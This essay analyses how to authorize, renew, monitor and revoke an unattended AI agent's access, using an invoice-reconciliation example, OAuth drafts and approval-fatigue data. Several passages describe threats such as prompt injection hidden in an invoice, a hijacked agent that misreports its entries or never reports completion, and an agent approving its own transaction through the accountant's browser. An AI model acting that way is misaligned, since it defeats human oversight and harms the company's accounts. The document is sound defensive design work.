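Many agent programs already ask the user to confirm risky steps. Rosomakho and colleagues point out that the service receiving the request may never receive this confirmation or any evidence of it that can be checked. In their design, the service itself requires the approval. They also separate the agent, which attempts the operation, from the client, which deals with the authorization server. In the invoice job, the client would be the company's agent service.

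1. The agent sends the journal entry with its ordinary access token. It also sends a header, `Accept-Txn-Challenge`, to show that it can handle a request for approval.
2. The accounting system returns a 401 error with a signed challenge. The challenge contains a transaction number, a structured description of the entry, the reason for requiring approval and an expiry time.
3. The agent passes the challenge to the client without changing it.
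4. The client checks the signature and forwards the challenge to the authorization server. The server returns an identifier for the pending request and the time it will stay open.
5. The server decides who has to approve, and asks them.
6. The client polls the server until it receives an access token for this one entry, a refusal or a notice that the request has expired.
7. The agent sends the entry again with the new token. The accounting system checks that the token matches the transaction number and the approved details.

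The server may grant less than the accounting system asked for, but it must not grant more. A token approved for an €18,400 entry therefore cannot be used to post a €184,000 one. For operations that are risky or unsafe to repeat, Rosomakho and colleagues recommend that the service accept each token only once.

The authorization server can send the request for approval to a manager, the owner of the data or an automated policy instead of the accountant, so this design suits night work better than one that depends on a particular person's login. The agent must not send the header in step 1 unless it can pass the challenge to a suitable client. An agent that can't do this would normally just get a refusal.

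### Saturday at 03:00

Suppose the accounting system requires approval for entries above €10,000. At 03:00 on Saturday, a worker tries to post an €18,400 correction and receives a challenge. The company has set its authorization server to keep pending requests open for 12 hours, so the accountant has until 15:00 to answer.

Before it moves on, the worker adds the following to its usual checkpoint of the entry and its idempotency key:

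- the invoice, payment and ledger figures behind the entry, and when it read them;
- the transaction number, the identifier of the pending request and the 15:00 deadline;
- a list of other corrections that depend on this one.

If the worker crashes at 04:00, its replacement can pick up the pending request without sending the accountant another one.

While it waits, the worker can still use its ordinary access token to read records, match other invoices and post corrections of up to €10,000. It has to set aside only the blocked entry and whatever depends on it. It should also keep refreshing as usual, since the wait counts towards both the idle timeout and the end of the authorization.

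Stopping the whole job would cause a longer delay. If the accountant answered at 08:20, the agent would lose five hours and 20 minutes and finish at 22:20 on Monday, still inside the 80-hour authorization. If nobody answered until 09:00 on Monday, it would lose 54 hours and need until 23:00 on Wednesday, almost two days after the authorization ended.

At 08:20, the accountant reads the request and approves it. The client's next poll returns an access token, which lasts two minutes in Rosomakho and colleagues' example. A worker has to be ready to use the token, because it could expire before a worker busy with another supplier used it.

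More than five hours have passed since the worker prepared the entry, so it has to check several things before posting:

1. Has anyone already posted the correction? A colleague working on Saturday morning might have done it by hand.
2. Have the invoice, the payments or the ledger changed? If the right amount is now €17,900, the approval does not cover it, and the agent needs a new one.
3. Is the quarter still open for entries?
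4. Does the agent still have permission to post? Approval of one entry should not undo a decision to withdraw the agent's wider access.

If everything matches, the worker posts the entry with its original idempotency key. If the accountant refuses, the server returns `access_denied`, and the agent should leave the correction for a person to resolve, because asking again in different words would pressure the accountant to give in. If the request expires, the agent still has no permission but can ask again at a more reasonable hour.

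### Requests that expire overnight

The 12-hour limit in this example is much longer than the values that the protocols' authors use to illustrate them:

| Method | Time limit in the published examples | Can it last all night? |
|---|---|---|
| CIBA | 2 minutes | Yes, if the server agrees |
| Step-up challenge | None defined | It needs the user at a browser |
| Transaction challenge | 5 minutes for the challenge and 5 for the pending request | Yes, if the server keeps the pending request open |
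| MCP task | 1 minute or 1 hour | Yes, and the server can set no limit |

These examples are not maximums, but if a developer copied a five-minute limit from them, the 03:00 request would expire at 03:05. An agent that retried immediately after each expiry would send 64 requests before 08:20, and a user who wakes up to 64 prompts may approve one just to stop them.

A CIBA client can ask for more time with the `requested_expiry` field. The invoice agent could request 43,200 seconds, but the server may choose another value, so the agent has to read the limit in the reply. Model Context Protocol also lets a server change a running task's time limit.

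The transaction challenge has a separate time limit for each step, and only the pending request needs a long one, because it has to last until someone wakes up. The challenge can expire after five minutes, since the client only has to deliver it. The approved token can expire after two minutes, since the agent only has to check and post the entry. Extending the pending request does not lengthen the life of any usable credential, so a thief gains much less from it than from a 12-hour access token.

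If the request waits longer, though, the approver may be looking at old figures. For an urgent entry, the company should send the request to someone on duty. For a correction that can wait, it could hold the notification until 08:00 and let the agent work on other invoices.

### What the approver sees

An approver can make a good decision only if the request explains what will happen. CIBA has an optional `binding_message`, but it has to be short and plain. Fernandez and colleagues give the example "W4SCT", a code that a shopper can compare on a till and a phone. The accountant, in bed at 03:00, has no other screen to compare it with, and the code doesn't describe the journal entry. CIBA lets companies add fields, so the accountant's company could include the amount and the supplier, but the basic version doesn't require them.

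The transaction challenge is better because it must contain structured details and a readable reason, and the accounting system signs both. If an attacker hides instructions in an invoice that make the agent describe a false €18,400 entry as "routine rounding", the authorization server must not base its decision on that description. It should show the accountant what the accounting system received.

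The signature proves only that the accounting system received this request, not that the supplier sent a genuine invoice or that the agent's reasoning was sound. The challenge can include a link to more information. For a large entry, the accountant should be able to see the invoice, the payments and the current ledger balance before deciding. If those documents are hard to read on a phone, it is safer to wait until the accountant reaches a computer.

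### Forged requests

An attacker who knows the accountant's email address could use a malicious or hijacked client to start a CIBA request, hoping the accountant will approve it half-asleep. CIBA offers an optional defence, a secret user code that the client must include before the server will contact the phone. The client must ask the user for this code each time and never store it, so the invoice agent can't supply it while the accountant is away.

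Fernandez and colleagues suggest waiving the code for clients that have already established a secure connection with the user, or that do not identify users by a fixed detail such as an email address. The invoice agent could identify the accountant with the ID token from Friday's login, which is much harder for an outsider to obtain than an email address. The agent can also sign its requests so the server can detect any changes to them.

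Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could also abuse step-up challenges to prompt users for unwanted logins, but they leave it to clients and authorization servers to guard against this. A service that demands stronger logins from only some users may also reveal which accounts are worth attacking. The rule for transaction challenges is stricter, requiring the authorization server to reject any challenge that lacks a valid signature or comes from a service it doesn't recognise.

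Attackers can also exploit these links. An attacker with their own account on the MCP server could start a request, copy the link and send it to the accountant. If the accountant logs in and consents on the genuine page it opens, a server that doesn't check whether the same person started the request would attach the new tokens to the attacker's account. The attacker could then read the company's invoices.

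To prevent this, the MCP server must check that the person who opens the link is the person who started the request, for example by comparing the login in the browser with the user behind the original call. The program running the agent must show the full address and not open it without consent. It should also highlight the domain and warn about suspicious characters. These rules don't protect against a fake email that links to an attacker's own website. The accountant can avoid this by opening the company's approval app directly instead of following a link.

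The agent might also try to answer the request. MCP requires the program to open the page in a way that keeps the model from seeing its contents or what the user types. But an agent that can control the accountant's logged-in browser, or read the messages that deliver approval codes, might still be able to approve its own €18,400 entry. The company should send approval requests to a device or account that the agent cannot use.

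## How often should a person have to renew an agent's access?

A company can also have a person renew the agent's access on a schedule instead of waiting until something blocks the agent. Without these check-ins, the invoice agent could spend all weekend acting on a decision that made sense only on Friday. But if the accountant has to check in every hour, the agent will lose whole nights waiting for answers, and the accountant may start approving requests without reading them.

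### How an approval goes out of date

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem authorization decay. A permission that was right when the user gave it can become stale, excessive or ambiguous. The task may end, the user's instructions may change, the data may become more sensitive, or something may corrupt the information the agent uses. Suppose the company learns on Saturday that one supplier may have sent false invoices. The agent can still post corrections to that supplier's records, although the accountant would now want a person to check them first.

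Expiring tokens solve only part of the problem, because their lifetimes don't depend on the task. Surapani and colleagues propose also tracking when the user gave approval, when the system last checked its rules and how many steps the agent has taken, because a call that is fine as the first step may not be as the fiftieth.

The paper also warns against asking people to renew access too often. People who get too many requests grow tired of them and choose "remember my approval", so frequent renewal can create broader permissions than rare renewal would. The paper reviews 89 sources and does not measure either effect.

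### Why logins have time limits

The best-known official limits are in SP 800-63B-4, a US standard for logins. NIST published it in July 2025 to replace a draft, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024). The standard has three levels of confidence in a user's identity, and NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets how long a session can last at each level before the user must re-authenticate:

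| Confidence in the login | Longest session | Longest time without activity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 days (recommended) | No limit required |
| High | 24 hours (recommended) | 1 hour (recommended) |
| Very high | 12 hours (required) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

NIST has relaxed its login guidance for the middle assurance level. An older version, *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, required a new login at that level every 12 hours and after 30 minutes without activity.

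According to NIST's *Session Management*, re-authentication is meant to confirm that the user has not walked away without logging out. NIST also advises against asking for credentials continually, because people respond with workarounds that defeat the purpose of the login.

Neither reason helps determine how often to renew an agent's access, because the accountant has deliberately left the agent unattended. NIST tells services not to treat an access token as a sign that the user is present. The 24-hour limit could stop the invoice agent while it is working correctly, as Google's re-authentication control can.

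### How people respond to frequent prompts

The most detailed figures on agents come from Anthropic. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant users could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another problem, approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

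Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reported Anthropic data from earlier in 2026 showing that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People seem to think harder about a whole plan, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

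Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to argue for an automatic checker in its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Even so, the refusal rate is so low that it would be unwise to rely on a person at the end of a long series of prompts.

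Many users also switch the prompts off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. This fits the warning from Surapani and colleagues about broad approvals.

Eight check-ins over a weekend are far fewer than 50 prompts in one session, so we can't use the 5% figure to predict how the accountant would behave. It is still a reason to ask one substantial question at each check-in instead of dozens of small ones.

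### The 90-day rule in open banking

Open banking has tested periodic renewal with ordinary customers. It lets people give another company, the provider, access to their bank account data. A budgeting app can combine accounts from several banks, and accounting software can import a firm's transactions while its owner is away.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive required customers to log in with at least two kinds of proof, known as strong customer authentication, each time they viewed an account online, even through a third-party provider. Background services could hardly work that way, so the European Banking Authority (EBA) wrote an exemption that took effect in September 2019. The EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) explains that a bank could skip this login for balances and recent transactions if the customer had completed it the first time and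 repeated it at least every 90 days.

The exemption was voluntary, so some banks asked for a login every 90 days, some more often, and others at every access. Someone with accounts at four banks had to log in separately at each, often on different dates.

Many customers did not renew access when the 90-day rule required it. FDATA, a trade association for financial technology companies, collected figures in 2020, mostly from established providers, and published them in its *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper*. Under the rule, the providers lost between 13% and 65% of their customers, depending on the type of business, and typically 20–40% at the 90-day mark. One provider's quarterly losses rose from just under 7% before open banking to 44% afterwards.

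Another provider's figures show that a missed renewal often did not mean that the customer wanted to leave. Out of every 100 customers:

- about 27 renewed on time;
- about 40 renewed late;
- about 33 did not renew, but more than half of these logged in to the service again later.

FDATA also cites a cloud accounting company's survey of nearly 500 bookkeepers and accountants. Almost 98% said the rule caused significant problems, and 77% said they often had to work with out-of-date records. The rule was meant to protect accounts, but it led some clients to suggest giving their accountant fuller access, by adding the accountant as a user of the bank account who could log in for them.

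FDATA represents companies that wanted the rule relaxed, and independent figures are scarce. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in its *Regulator Assessment* (2021) that it knew of no data for estimating how much a change would reduce the losses. The percentages are good evidence that many people miss renewals, but they may overstate how many people a typical provider would lose.

The UK changed its rule first, on 29 November 2021, when the FCA replaced re-authentication at the bank with re-consent at the provider, as OBIE's *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) reported. Customers still had to confirm access every 90 days, but they could do so in the app they already used, without strong authentication. Banks could apply the new exemption from 26 March 2022, and providers had to start asking for confirmation by 26 July, according to Vixio's *AISPs Win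 As FCA Changes SCA Rules* (2021). Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS* notes that the exemption was optional for banks, though the FCA strongly encouraged them to use it.

The EU kept re-authentication at the bank but lengthened the interval to 180 days and made the exemption mandatory when a customer uses a provider. The European Commission adopted the change on 3 August 2022, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending the RTS as regards the 90-day exemption* (2022). Some respondents to the EBA's consultation wanted to keep 90 days because they feared fraud, while others asked for a year or no renewal. Removing renewal would have required changing the directive, which the EBA (2022) had no power to do. The 180-day interval was therefore a compromise within the existing law. FDATA expected a similar loss of customers at day 180.

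For someone with one budgeting app and four banks, the old rule meant about 16 bank logins a year. The EU's change reduced this to about eight. At banks that adopted the UK exemption, the customer would need no routine logins after the first. They would instead give about four confirmations a year if the app asked about all the accounts together.

The UK's Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the FCA, argued that some friction in renewing access is desirable. It accepted that re-authenticating every 90 days might be too burdensome but preferred a longer interval, such as six months or a year, to removing the requirement entirely. Its main reason was that cutting off access when customers do nothing protects inactive customers and people who are less confident with technology.

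New EU payment rules will also make access easier to end. Clifford Chance expects them to apply in the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026). According to Finologee, a company that sells software to banks, each bank will have to provide a dashboard that shows when each consent expires and when the provider used the data. Customers will be able to withdraw a consent there and restore it within 48 hours. The renewal date matters less if people can see and stop access at any time.

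### How far bank data resembles an agent's task

Like the invoice agent, accounting software that imports bank data overnight needs access while the user is away. In both cases, a missed renewal is weak evidence of what the user wants. The EBA named cloud accounting among the services that frequent logins had harmed.

The risks are very different, however. The exemption covers only balances and the last 90 days of transactions, whereas the invoice agent can change the company's accounts. Open-banking providers are regulated firms that must identify themselves with a certificate at each access and watch for fraud. They can normally check an account only four times a day when the customer is absent, according to FDATA, while an agent may send thousands of requests over a weekend. The agent also chooses its own next step, and an instruction hidden in an invoice could influence that choice.

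A bank feed may also continue for years, while the invoice job lasts 72 hours, so a 90-day renewal would never fall during it. The open-banking experience is a reason to make renewal easy, but it doesn't show whether a company should require renewal every eight hours or every 24 for an agent that posts journal entries.

### Check-ins by the clock, by risk or by stage

A fixed interval is simple. The accountant knows when requests will come, and the agent cannot avoid them by appearing to behave well. But the schedule is set without regard to the state of the work, so a check-in at 01:00 on Saturday might interrupt the agent halfway through a correction, or come when the accountant has nothing worth reviewing.

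A risk-triggered check-in happens only when something looks wrong. Under the EU rule, a bank can demand a new login before the 180 days are up if it has documented reasons to suspect unauthorized or fraudulent access. Claude Code's automatic checker blocks risky actions, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's experiment, this checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the testers did. A trigger also cannot react to information that never reaches it, such as a phone call telling the accountant about the false invoices.

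Check-ins can also follow the stages of the work. The invoice agent could match the payments, draft all the corrections and then ask the accountant before posting any of them. The accountant would see a complete proposal. Claude Code users rejected similar proposals, in the form of plans, more often than single commands. Surapani and colleagues recommend that such a request offer more than yes or no, so the accountant could also edit the proposal or approve only part of it.

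But an agent that gets stuck while matching payments might never reach the next stage, so stage-based check-ins also need a time limit. For the invoice job, the best arrangement seems to be a check-in before posting, another whenever a risk trigger occurs, and one at a fixed interval in case neither happens.

### What silence should mean

The company also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers a renewal request. Under NIST's rule, a login session ends when its time runs out. The Consumer Panel wanted access to bank data to end the same way. According to FDATA's figures, though, many of the customers who lost access still wanted the service.

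Instead of stopping completely after a missed check-in, an agent can keep reading but make no changes. Suppose the agent spends 50 minutes of each hour of the invoice job reading and matching, and ten minutes posting. The accountant misses the check-in at 01:00 on Saturday, sees no messages until 09:00 on Monday and then approves the rest of the job.

| If silence means | The agent's weekend after 01:00 on Saturday | Job finishes | Posting time without confirmation |
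|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | It does nothing | 01:00 on Thursday | None |
| Continue read-only | It matches the remaining invoices and drafts corrections | 19:40 on Monday | None |
| Carry on | It matches invoices and posts corrections | 17:00 on Monday | 9 hours 20 minutes |

In this example, continuing with read-only access delays the job by two hours and 40 minutes, compared with 56 hours if the agent stops. Stopping would also take the job past its 80-hour authorization, which ends at 01:00 on Tuesday. The difference in delay would be smaller if the agent had to post some corrections before it could draft others.

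Read-only access is still risky, because a hijacked agent could keep copying the company's financial records. That helps explain why the Consumer Panel wanted a budgeting app to lose all access if the user doesn't respond, since such an app only reads data. For the invoice agent, read-only access is a reasonable response to one missed check-in, provided that it ends on a fixed date and that all access stops if there is a serious warning sign.

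The authorization server should enforce the restriction by leaving the posting scope out of the next access token, though the old token may allow posting until it expires. If the agent keeps its access when the accountant doesn't reply, the message is only a notification, and the company should not count it as a safeguard.

### How much time check-ins add

If the agent stops at every check-in until it gets an answer, the waiting adds up quickly. With a check-in after every eight hours of work, 72 hours of work requires eight check-ins, since the job ends at hour 72 and doesn't need one then. If the average wait is three hours, the agent spends 24 hours waiting and the job takes 96 hours, until 17:00 on Tuesday.

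In general, let *T* be the hours of work, *k* the hours between check-ins and *w* the average wait. If *k* divides evenly into *T*, the job takes *T* + (*T*/*k* − 1) × *w* hours.

A person who checks in more often can catch a problem sooner. If check-ins are *k* hours apart and something goes wrong at a random moment, the agent works for *k*/2 hours on average before a person has a chance to notice.

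| Work between check-ins | Number of check-ins | Total time with a three-hour wait | Average work before the next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 17 | 123 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 hours | 8 | 96 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 hours | 5 | 87 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 2 | 78 hours | 12 hours |
| No check-ins | 0 | 72 hours | 36 hours, until the job ends |

Moving from no check-ins to one every 24 hours cuts the average from 36 hours to 12 and adds only six hours to the job. Moving from every eight hours to every four cuts the average by two hours but adds 27 hours to the job. Of the schedules with check-ins in the table, only the 24-hour one fits within the 80-hour authorization.

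These averages assume that the accountant notices the problem at the first check-in after it starts. If the accountant notices it with probability *p* at each check-in, the average on a long job becomes *k* × (1/*p* − 1/2). With a check-in every eight hours and a 50% chance of noticing, the average is 12 hours of work. If the company doubled the number of check-ins and the accountant became half as likely to notice the problem at each one, the average would rise to 14 hours. More frequent check-ins would then slow the job down and let problems last longer.

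### Asking before the deadline

The agent can avoid most of the waiting by sending each renewal request before its access expires. NIST likewise allows services to warn users before a login session ends and let them re-authenticate in time. If every answer took exactly three hours, asking three hours early would remove the delay, and the job would take 72 hours.

Real answers vary. Suppose that many come quickly and a few take much longer, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If the agent asks *L* hours early, the average delay that remains at each check-in is *w* × e^(−*L*/*w*), where e is about 2.718. With an average wait of three hours, the eight check-ins have these effects:

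| Notice given | Total delay | Length of the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 hours | 96 hours |
| 3 hours | 8.8 hours | 80.8 hours |
| 6 hours | 3.2 hours | 75.2 hours |

Six hours' notice removes about 86% of the delay and also helps at night. With no delays, the invoice job's check-ins fall at 01:00, 09:00 and 17:00, so the requests would go out at 19:00, 03:00 and 11:00. If the phone held the 03:00 request until 08:00 and the accountant answered within an hour, the agent would not have to stop.

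When a person answers a check-in early, the extension should start from the old deadline, not from the time of the answer. Otherwise, an accountant who always answered three hours early would gain only five hours of access each time, and the job would need 13 check-ins instead of eight.

The disadvantage is that the accountant bases the decision on older information. A request sent at 19:00 on Friday describes two hours of work, but the approval lets the agent continue until 09:00 on Saturday, 14 hours later. The company can reduce this risk by updating the summary when the accountant opens it and by cancelling the approval if a risk trigger goes off in the meantime. The accountant should also be able to stop the agent immediately, even after approving the next eight hours.

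## Can renewal depend on the approved task instead of the clock?

A scheduled check-in renews an agent's access for a set number of hours, whatever happens to the job. In two recent proposals, a server keeps a record of the approved task and checks it whenever the agent renews its access, so cancelling the task also ends the agent's access.

### Sessions and missions

Suppose the finance director calls off the reconciliation at 10:00 on Saturday because an auditor wants the quarter's accounts left alone. At 10:20, the machine running the agent crashes. The surrounding software restarts the agent on another machine from its last checkpoint, and the refresh token still works. By 10:25, all five workers are posting corrections again.

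In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, McGuinness (2026) points out that ordinary OAuth doesn't check whether the user's approval of a task still stands, even when each token is valid and each request is within its permissions. McGuinness therefore distinguishes an agent's session from its mission. The session is the saved state that lets the agent resume after an interruption, and is unrelated to the accountant's browser login. The mission is the recorded, approved task, which shows whether the agent is still allowed to continue.

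The idea is older than AI agents. In 1997, Thomas and Sandhu proposed task-based authorization for office workflows. A permission would switch on when its step of the task began, allow a limited number of uses, and switch off when the step was complete. Park and Sandhu's usage control model, from the early 2000s, added checks that continue during access, so a system can withdraw a permission as soon as a condition stops holding. The new proposals are more modest and mainly check the task when the agent asks for another token.

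### Approving the invoice job as a mission

McGuinness's proposal adds missions to OAuth. It is an Internet-Draft, and McGuinness published revision 00 on 6 July 2026. Its worked example also has an agent reconciling a quarter's invoices, so the accountant's job fits it with few changes:

1. At 17:00 on Friday, the agent sends the authorization server a description of the task. This contains the goal, the systems the agent needs, any limits in plain language, and an end time, here 01:00 on Tuesday. The agent sends it directly to the server, because other software could alter it on the way through a browser.
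2. The server turns the description into specific permissions. The agent may read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September, and may post journal entries of up to €10,000.
3. The accountant logs in, sees these permissions alongside the goal, and approves them. A screen that showed only the goal would break the draft's rules.
4. The server records the mission as active. It also stores cryptographic fingerprints of the description and the permissions, so an auditor can detect later changes to either.
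5. The server issues an access token that contains the permissions and the mission's identifier. The accounting system can apply the limits by reading the token, without contacting the server.
6. At each refresh, the server looks up the mission and issues a new token only if the mission is still active.

Step 1 requires an end time, whereas ordinary OAuth has no standard field for how long the work will take. The agent's side proposes the end time, so the company still needs its own maximum. In McGuinness's example, the mission for one reconciliation lasts 77 days, from 15 October to 31 December.

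A mission has three possible states:

| State | How the mission reaches it | What happens at the next refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Someone approves the mission | The server issues a new access token |
| Revoked | The user, the approver or an administrator ends the mission | The server refuses |
| Expired | The end time passes | The server refuses |

The last two states are permanent. No token may outlive the mission, so a token the agent requests at 00:58 on Tuesday lasts two minutes.

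In the Saturday example, an administrator could revoke the mission at 10:00 using only its identifier. The restarted agent would get an `invalid_grant` error at its next refresh, no matter how much of its session had survived. With ordinary OAuth, the administrator would have had to find and cancel the job's tokens individually. But the decision has to reach the authorization server. If the director only noted it in the company's planning software, the mission would still be active and the agent would keep running.

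The agent can ask for a narrower token, such as one that only reads invoices, but it can't exceed the permissions the accountant approved. Under a €10,000 ceiling, the agent would need a new mission to post the €18,400 correction from 03:00, even if the accountant woke up and gave the separate approval it required. A company that wants to allow such exceptions should set a higher ceiling and have the accounting system require approval for entries above €10,000.

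The accounting system also has to enforce the permissions. If it checks only ordinary OAuth scopes, it may accept an entry above the €10,000 ceiling. And if it accepts tokens issued outside any mission, an agent that still has a refresh token from an earlier job could keep working after the revocation. McGuinness lets a system require mission tokens to prevent this.

Refresh tokens issued under a mission must be either bound to a key or rotated. Key binding suits the invoice job better, since rotation would bring back the race that can lock out all five workers. McGuinness also recommends a separate mission for each task, whereas a standing delegation covers many runs.

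### A cap on the number of tokens

The task description can include `max_derivations`, a cap on how many times the server may issue tokens under the mission. The first exchange and each refresh count toward the cap, but failed attempts do not. The server has to check and update the count in the same operation that issues the token, so that two workers cannot both take the last allowed token.

McGuinness's example combines a cap of 200 with access tokens that last 300 seconds. An agent that needs continuous access for 72 hours would use 864 of these tokens:

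72 × 60 ÷ 5 = 864

With a cap of 200, the invoice agent would lose access after 16 hours and 40 minutes, at 09:40 on Saturday. The server would return the same `invalid_grant` error as for a revoked or expired mission, so the agent could not tell from the error code alone that it had reached the cap. The cap is part of the approved record, so nobody can raise it afterwards, and the accountant would have to approve a new mission. If that happened at 09:00 on Monday, the job would finish at 16:20 on Wednesday.

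The example may be correct, because an agent that requested a token only when it had work to do could make 200 tokens last for weeks. An agent that works continuously would use up a cap of *N* tokens in *N* × *a* ÷ *s*, where *a* is the lifetime of each token and *s* is the number of separate tokens the agent keeps valid at once.

| Token arrangement | Tokens needed for 72 hours | How long a cap of 200 lasts |
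|---|---|---|
| One shared token, 1 hour | 72 | 200 hours |
| One shared token, 15 minutes | 288 | 50 hours |
| One shared token, 5 minutes | 864 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Five workers with their own 5-minute tokens | 4,320 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Refreshing early also uses up the cap. If the agent replaced each five-minute token after four minutes, it would need 1,080 instead of 864.

For an agent that runs continuously, the cap therefore acts as a time limit, and shorter token lifetimes make the agent reach it sooner. The cap is also a poor measure of work, because an idle agent that keeps refreshing uses as many tokens as a busy one, while an agent that posts 100 wrong entries in five minutes may use only one. It is more useful against an agent that starts creating helpers uncontrollably, each with its own token. For the invoice job, a cap of about 1,200 tokens would catch that without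 interfering with normal refreshing.

### AAuth has no refresh token

Hardt's AAuth is a separate protocol that does not use refresh tokens. The latest version on the IETF site, revision 11, dated 25 September 2026, is still an Internet-Draft. In AAuth, a "person server" acts for the accountant. It stores missions, requests consent and logs what the agent has requested.

An access token, which Hardt calls an auth token, can last for an hour at most. To get the next one, the agent repeats the authorization:

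1. It asks the accounting system for a resource token, which is a signed statement of the access it is requesting. This should last no more than five minutes.
2. It takes the resource token to the person server.
3. The person server checks that the mission is active and compares the request with the mission's description and log.
4. It issues a new access token, refuses, or asks the accountant.

The accounting system therefore takes part in every renewal, which it doesn't in an ordinary OAuth refresh. If the company closed the quarter to new entries on Sunday, then at the renewal an hour later the accounting system could leave out the posting permission, require a fresh login, or refuse to renew the credential.

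The disadvantage is extra traffic and dependence on another server. Hardt recommends replacing a token once it has less than five minutes left, so a one-hour token is good for 55 minutes and the invoice job needs 79 of them. The agent also has to renew its tokens in the right order, because a token can't outlive the one used to get it. If the agent presents a token with 30 seconds left, the new token will also last 30 seconds. The accountant may not have to answer all 79 requests, though, because the person server can decide most of them alone.

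The protocol has changed a good deal since June, when it was at revision 05. Hardt has removed the separate header that carried the mission and put a fingerprint of the mission into the tokens instead. The person server now accepts three kinds of mission request from the agent: proposals, updates and completion reports. Hardt has also added an error for missions that have ended and rewritten the rules for revoking tokens. The change log shows nothing that would bring back refresh tokens.

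### Specific permissions or a written description

McGuinness and Hardt disagree about what a mission should contain. McGuinness wants specific permissions that software can check. Hardt's missions are descriptions in ordinary language, such as a plan to book a holiday for about $5,000. They can also list approved tools and services, but the protocol doesn't enforce the tool list, and the agent can ask for access to services that aren't listed.

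Hardt argues that earlier attempts to write permissions in a form every service could understand did not scale. A rule can establish whether an agent may read a database, but it is much harder to write one that decides whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Hardt would leave that judgement to a supervisor (a person, an automated system or another AI agent) that can see the whole mission.

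Both approaches have a weakness in the invoice job. If the agent posts 40 corrections of €9,900 to one supplier's account, each is within McGuinness's fixed €10,000 ceiling, but a supervisor who reads the log might well find the pattern strange. However, the agent supplies its own reasons for each request, and if a planted instruction has taken it over, those reasons may be false and could still persuade the supervisor. The fixed ceiling applies however persuasive the agent is. For a job that can change a company's accounts overnight, I would want the fixed limits first, with the supervisor added to them.

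| | Mission-Bound Authorization | AAuth |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent renews access | With a refresh token | By repeating the authorization |
| Longest access token | No fixed maximum | 1 hour |
| End date for the mission | Required | Optional |
| What the approver agrees to | Specific permissions | A written description |
| If the work grows | A person must approve a new mission | The person server may accept an update by itself |
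| If the agent finishes early | The mission stays active | The agent reports, and a person accepts or rejects the report |

### Who decides that the task is finished?

In AAuth, an agent reports that it is done by sending the person server a summary, which might list the number of invoices it matched and the corrections it posted. This report does not end the mission by itself. The accountant can accept the summary, which ends the mission permanently, or ask questions, which leaves it active.

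This works well if the agent finishes on time at 17:00 on Monday, while the accountant is at work. If it finishes at 06:00 on Saturday, the accountant may not answer its report for 51 hours, and the agent can keep renewing its access throughout. A hijacked agent could never report at all. The end date is optional, and without one the mission would then run until somebody revoked it, so the company should always set a date.

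McGuinness's core draft has no "completed" state. The task description can list signs of success, such as "all invoices reconciled", but the server only shows these to the approver and must not use them to control access. Unless someone revokes it, the mission stays active for another eight hours after the agent finishes on Monday at 17:00, or for another 74 days if it is a 77-day mission.

This is easier in older systems such as Hadoop and AWS, which can end a job's credentials when the job completes because they can detect when its program stops. But an AI agent's program can stop with half the invoices unmatched, or keep running long after matching the last one. The agent may also be wrong about its own work, which is a good reason to have a person check its report.

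A sensible compromise would be to withdraw the agent's permission to post as soon as it reports completion, but let it keep read access until the accountant accepts the work. The agent could then answer questions about the work but not change anything. Neither draft requires this, though the server in either design can issue a narrower token.

### Stopping work that is already under way

Revoking a mission stops new tokens. It does not by itself cancel the ones the agent already holds.

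| What the agent holds when the mission ends | Longest it may still work |
|---|---|
| A five-minute access token under Mission-Bound Authorization | 5 minutes |
| An AAuth access token | 1 hour |
| An AAuth agent token, if the accounting system accepts it directly | 24 hours, at Hardt's recommended maximum |

If each of the five workers posts one entry a minute, they could post 25 more entries in the five minutes after the finance director calls off the job, or 300 in an hour.

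Both designs offer a faster method. Under McGuinness's proposal, the accounting system can check the mission with the authorization server at each request, which adds an extra call. In AAuth, the person server should send the accounting system a message to reject outstanding tokens. But an accounting system that can't receive that message will accept them until they expire, as Hardt acknowledges in the IETF draft.

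Actions that the accounting system has already accepted are harder to deal with. If the system posts entries in a batch at midnight, those the agent submitted at 09:55 on Saturday may still go through, even though the mission ended at 10:00. Revocation can also leave a correction half-finished, as an expired token can, but after revocation the worker no longer has permission to complete it later.

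So the company needs a procedure for stopping a job, and revoking the mission is only the start of it:

1. Revoke the mission.
2. Have the accounting system reject the tokens already issued.
3. Delete any entries that are still waiting to post.
4. Stop the workers and save their checkpoints.
5. Have a person look for half-finished corrections, and complete or undo them.

The software that restarts crashed agents should also check that the mission is still active before it loads a checkpoint. The agent's next refresh would detect that the mission had ended, but the agent might use a still-valid token before then.

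### When the job has to wait for a person

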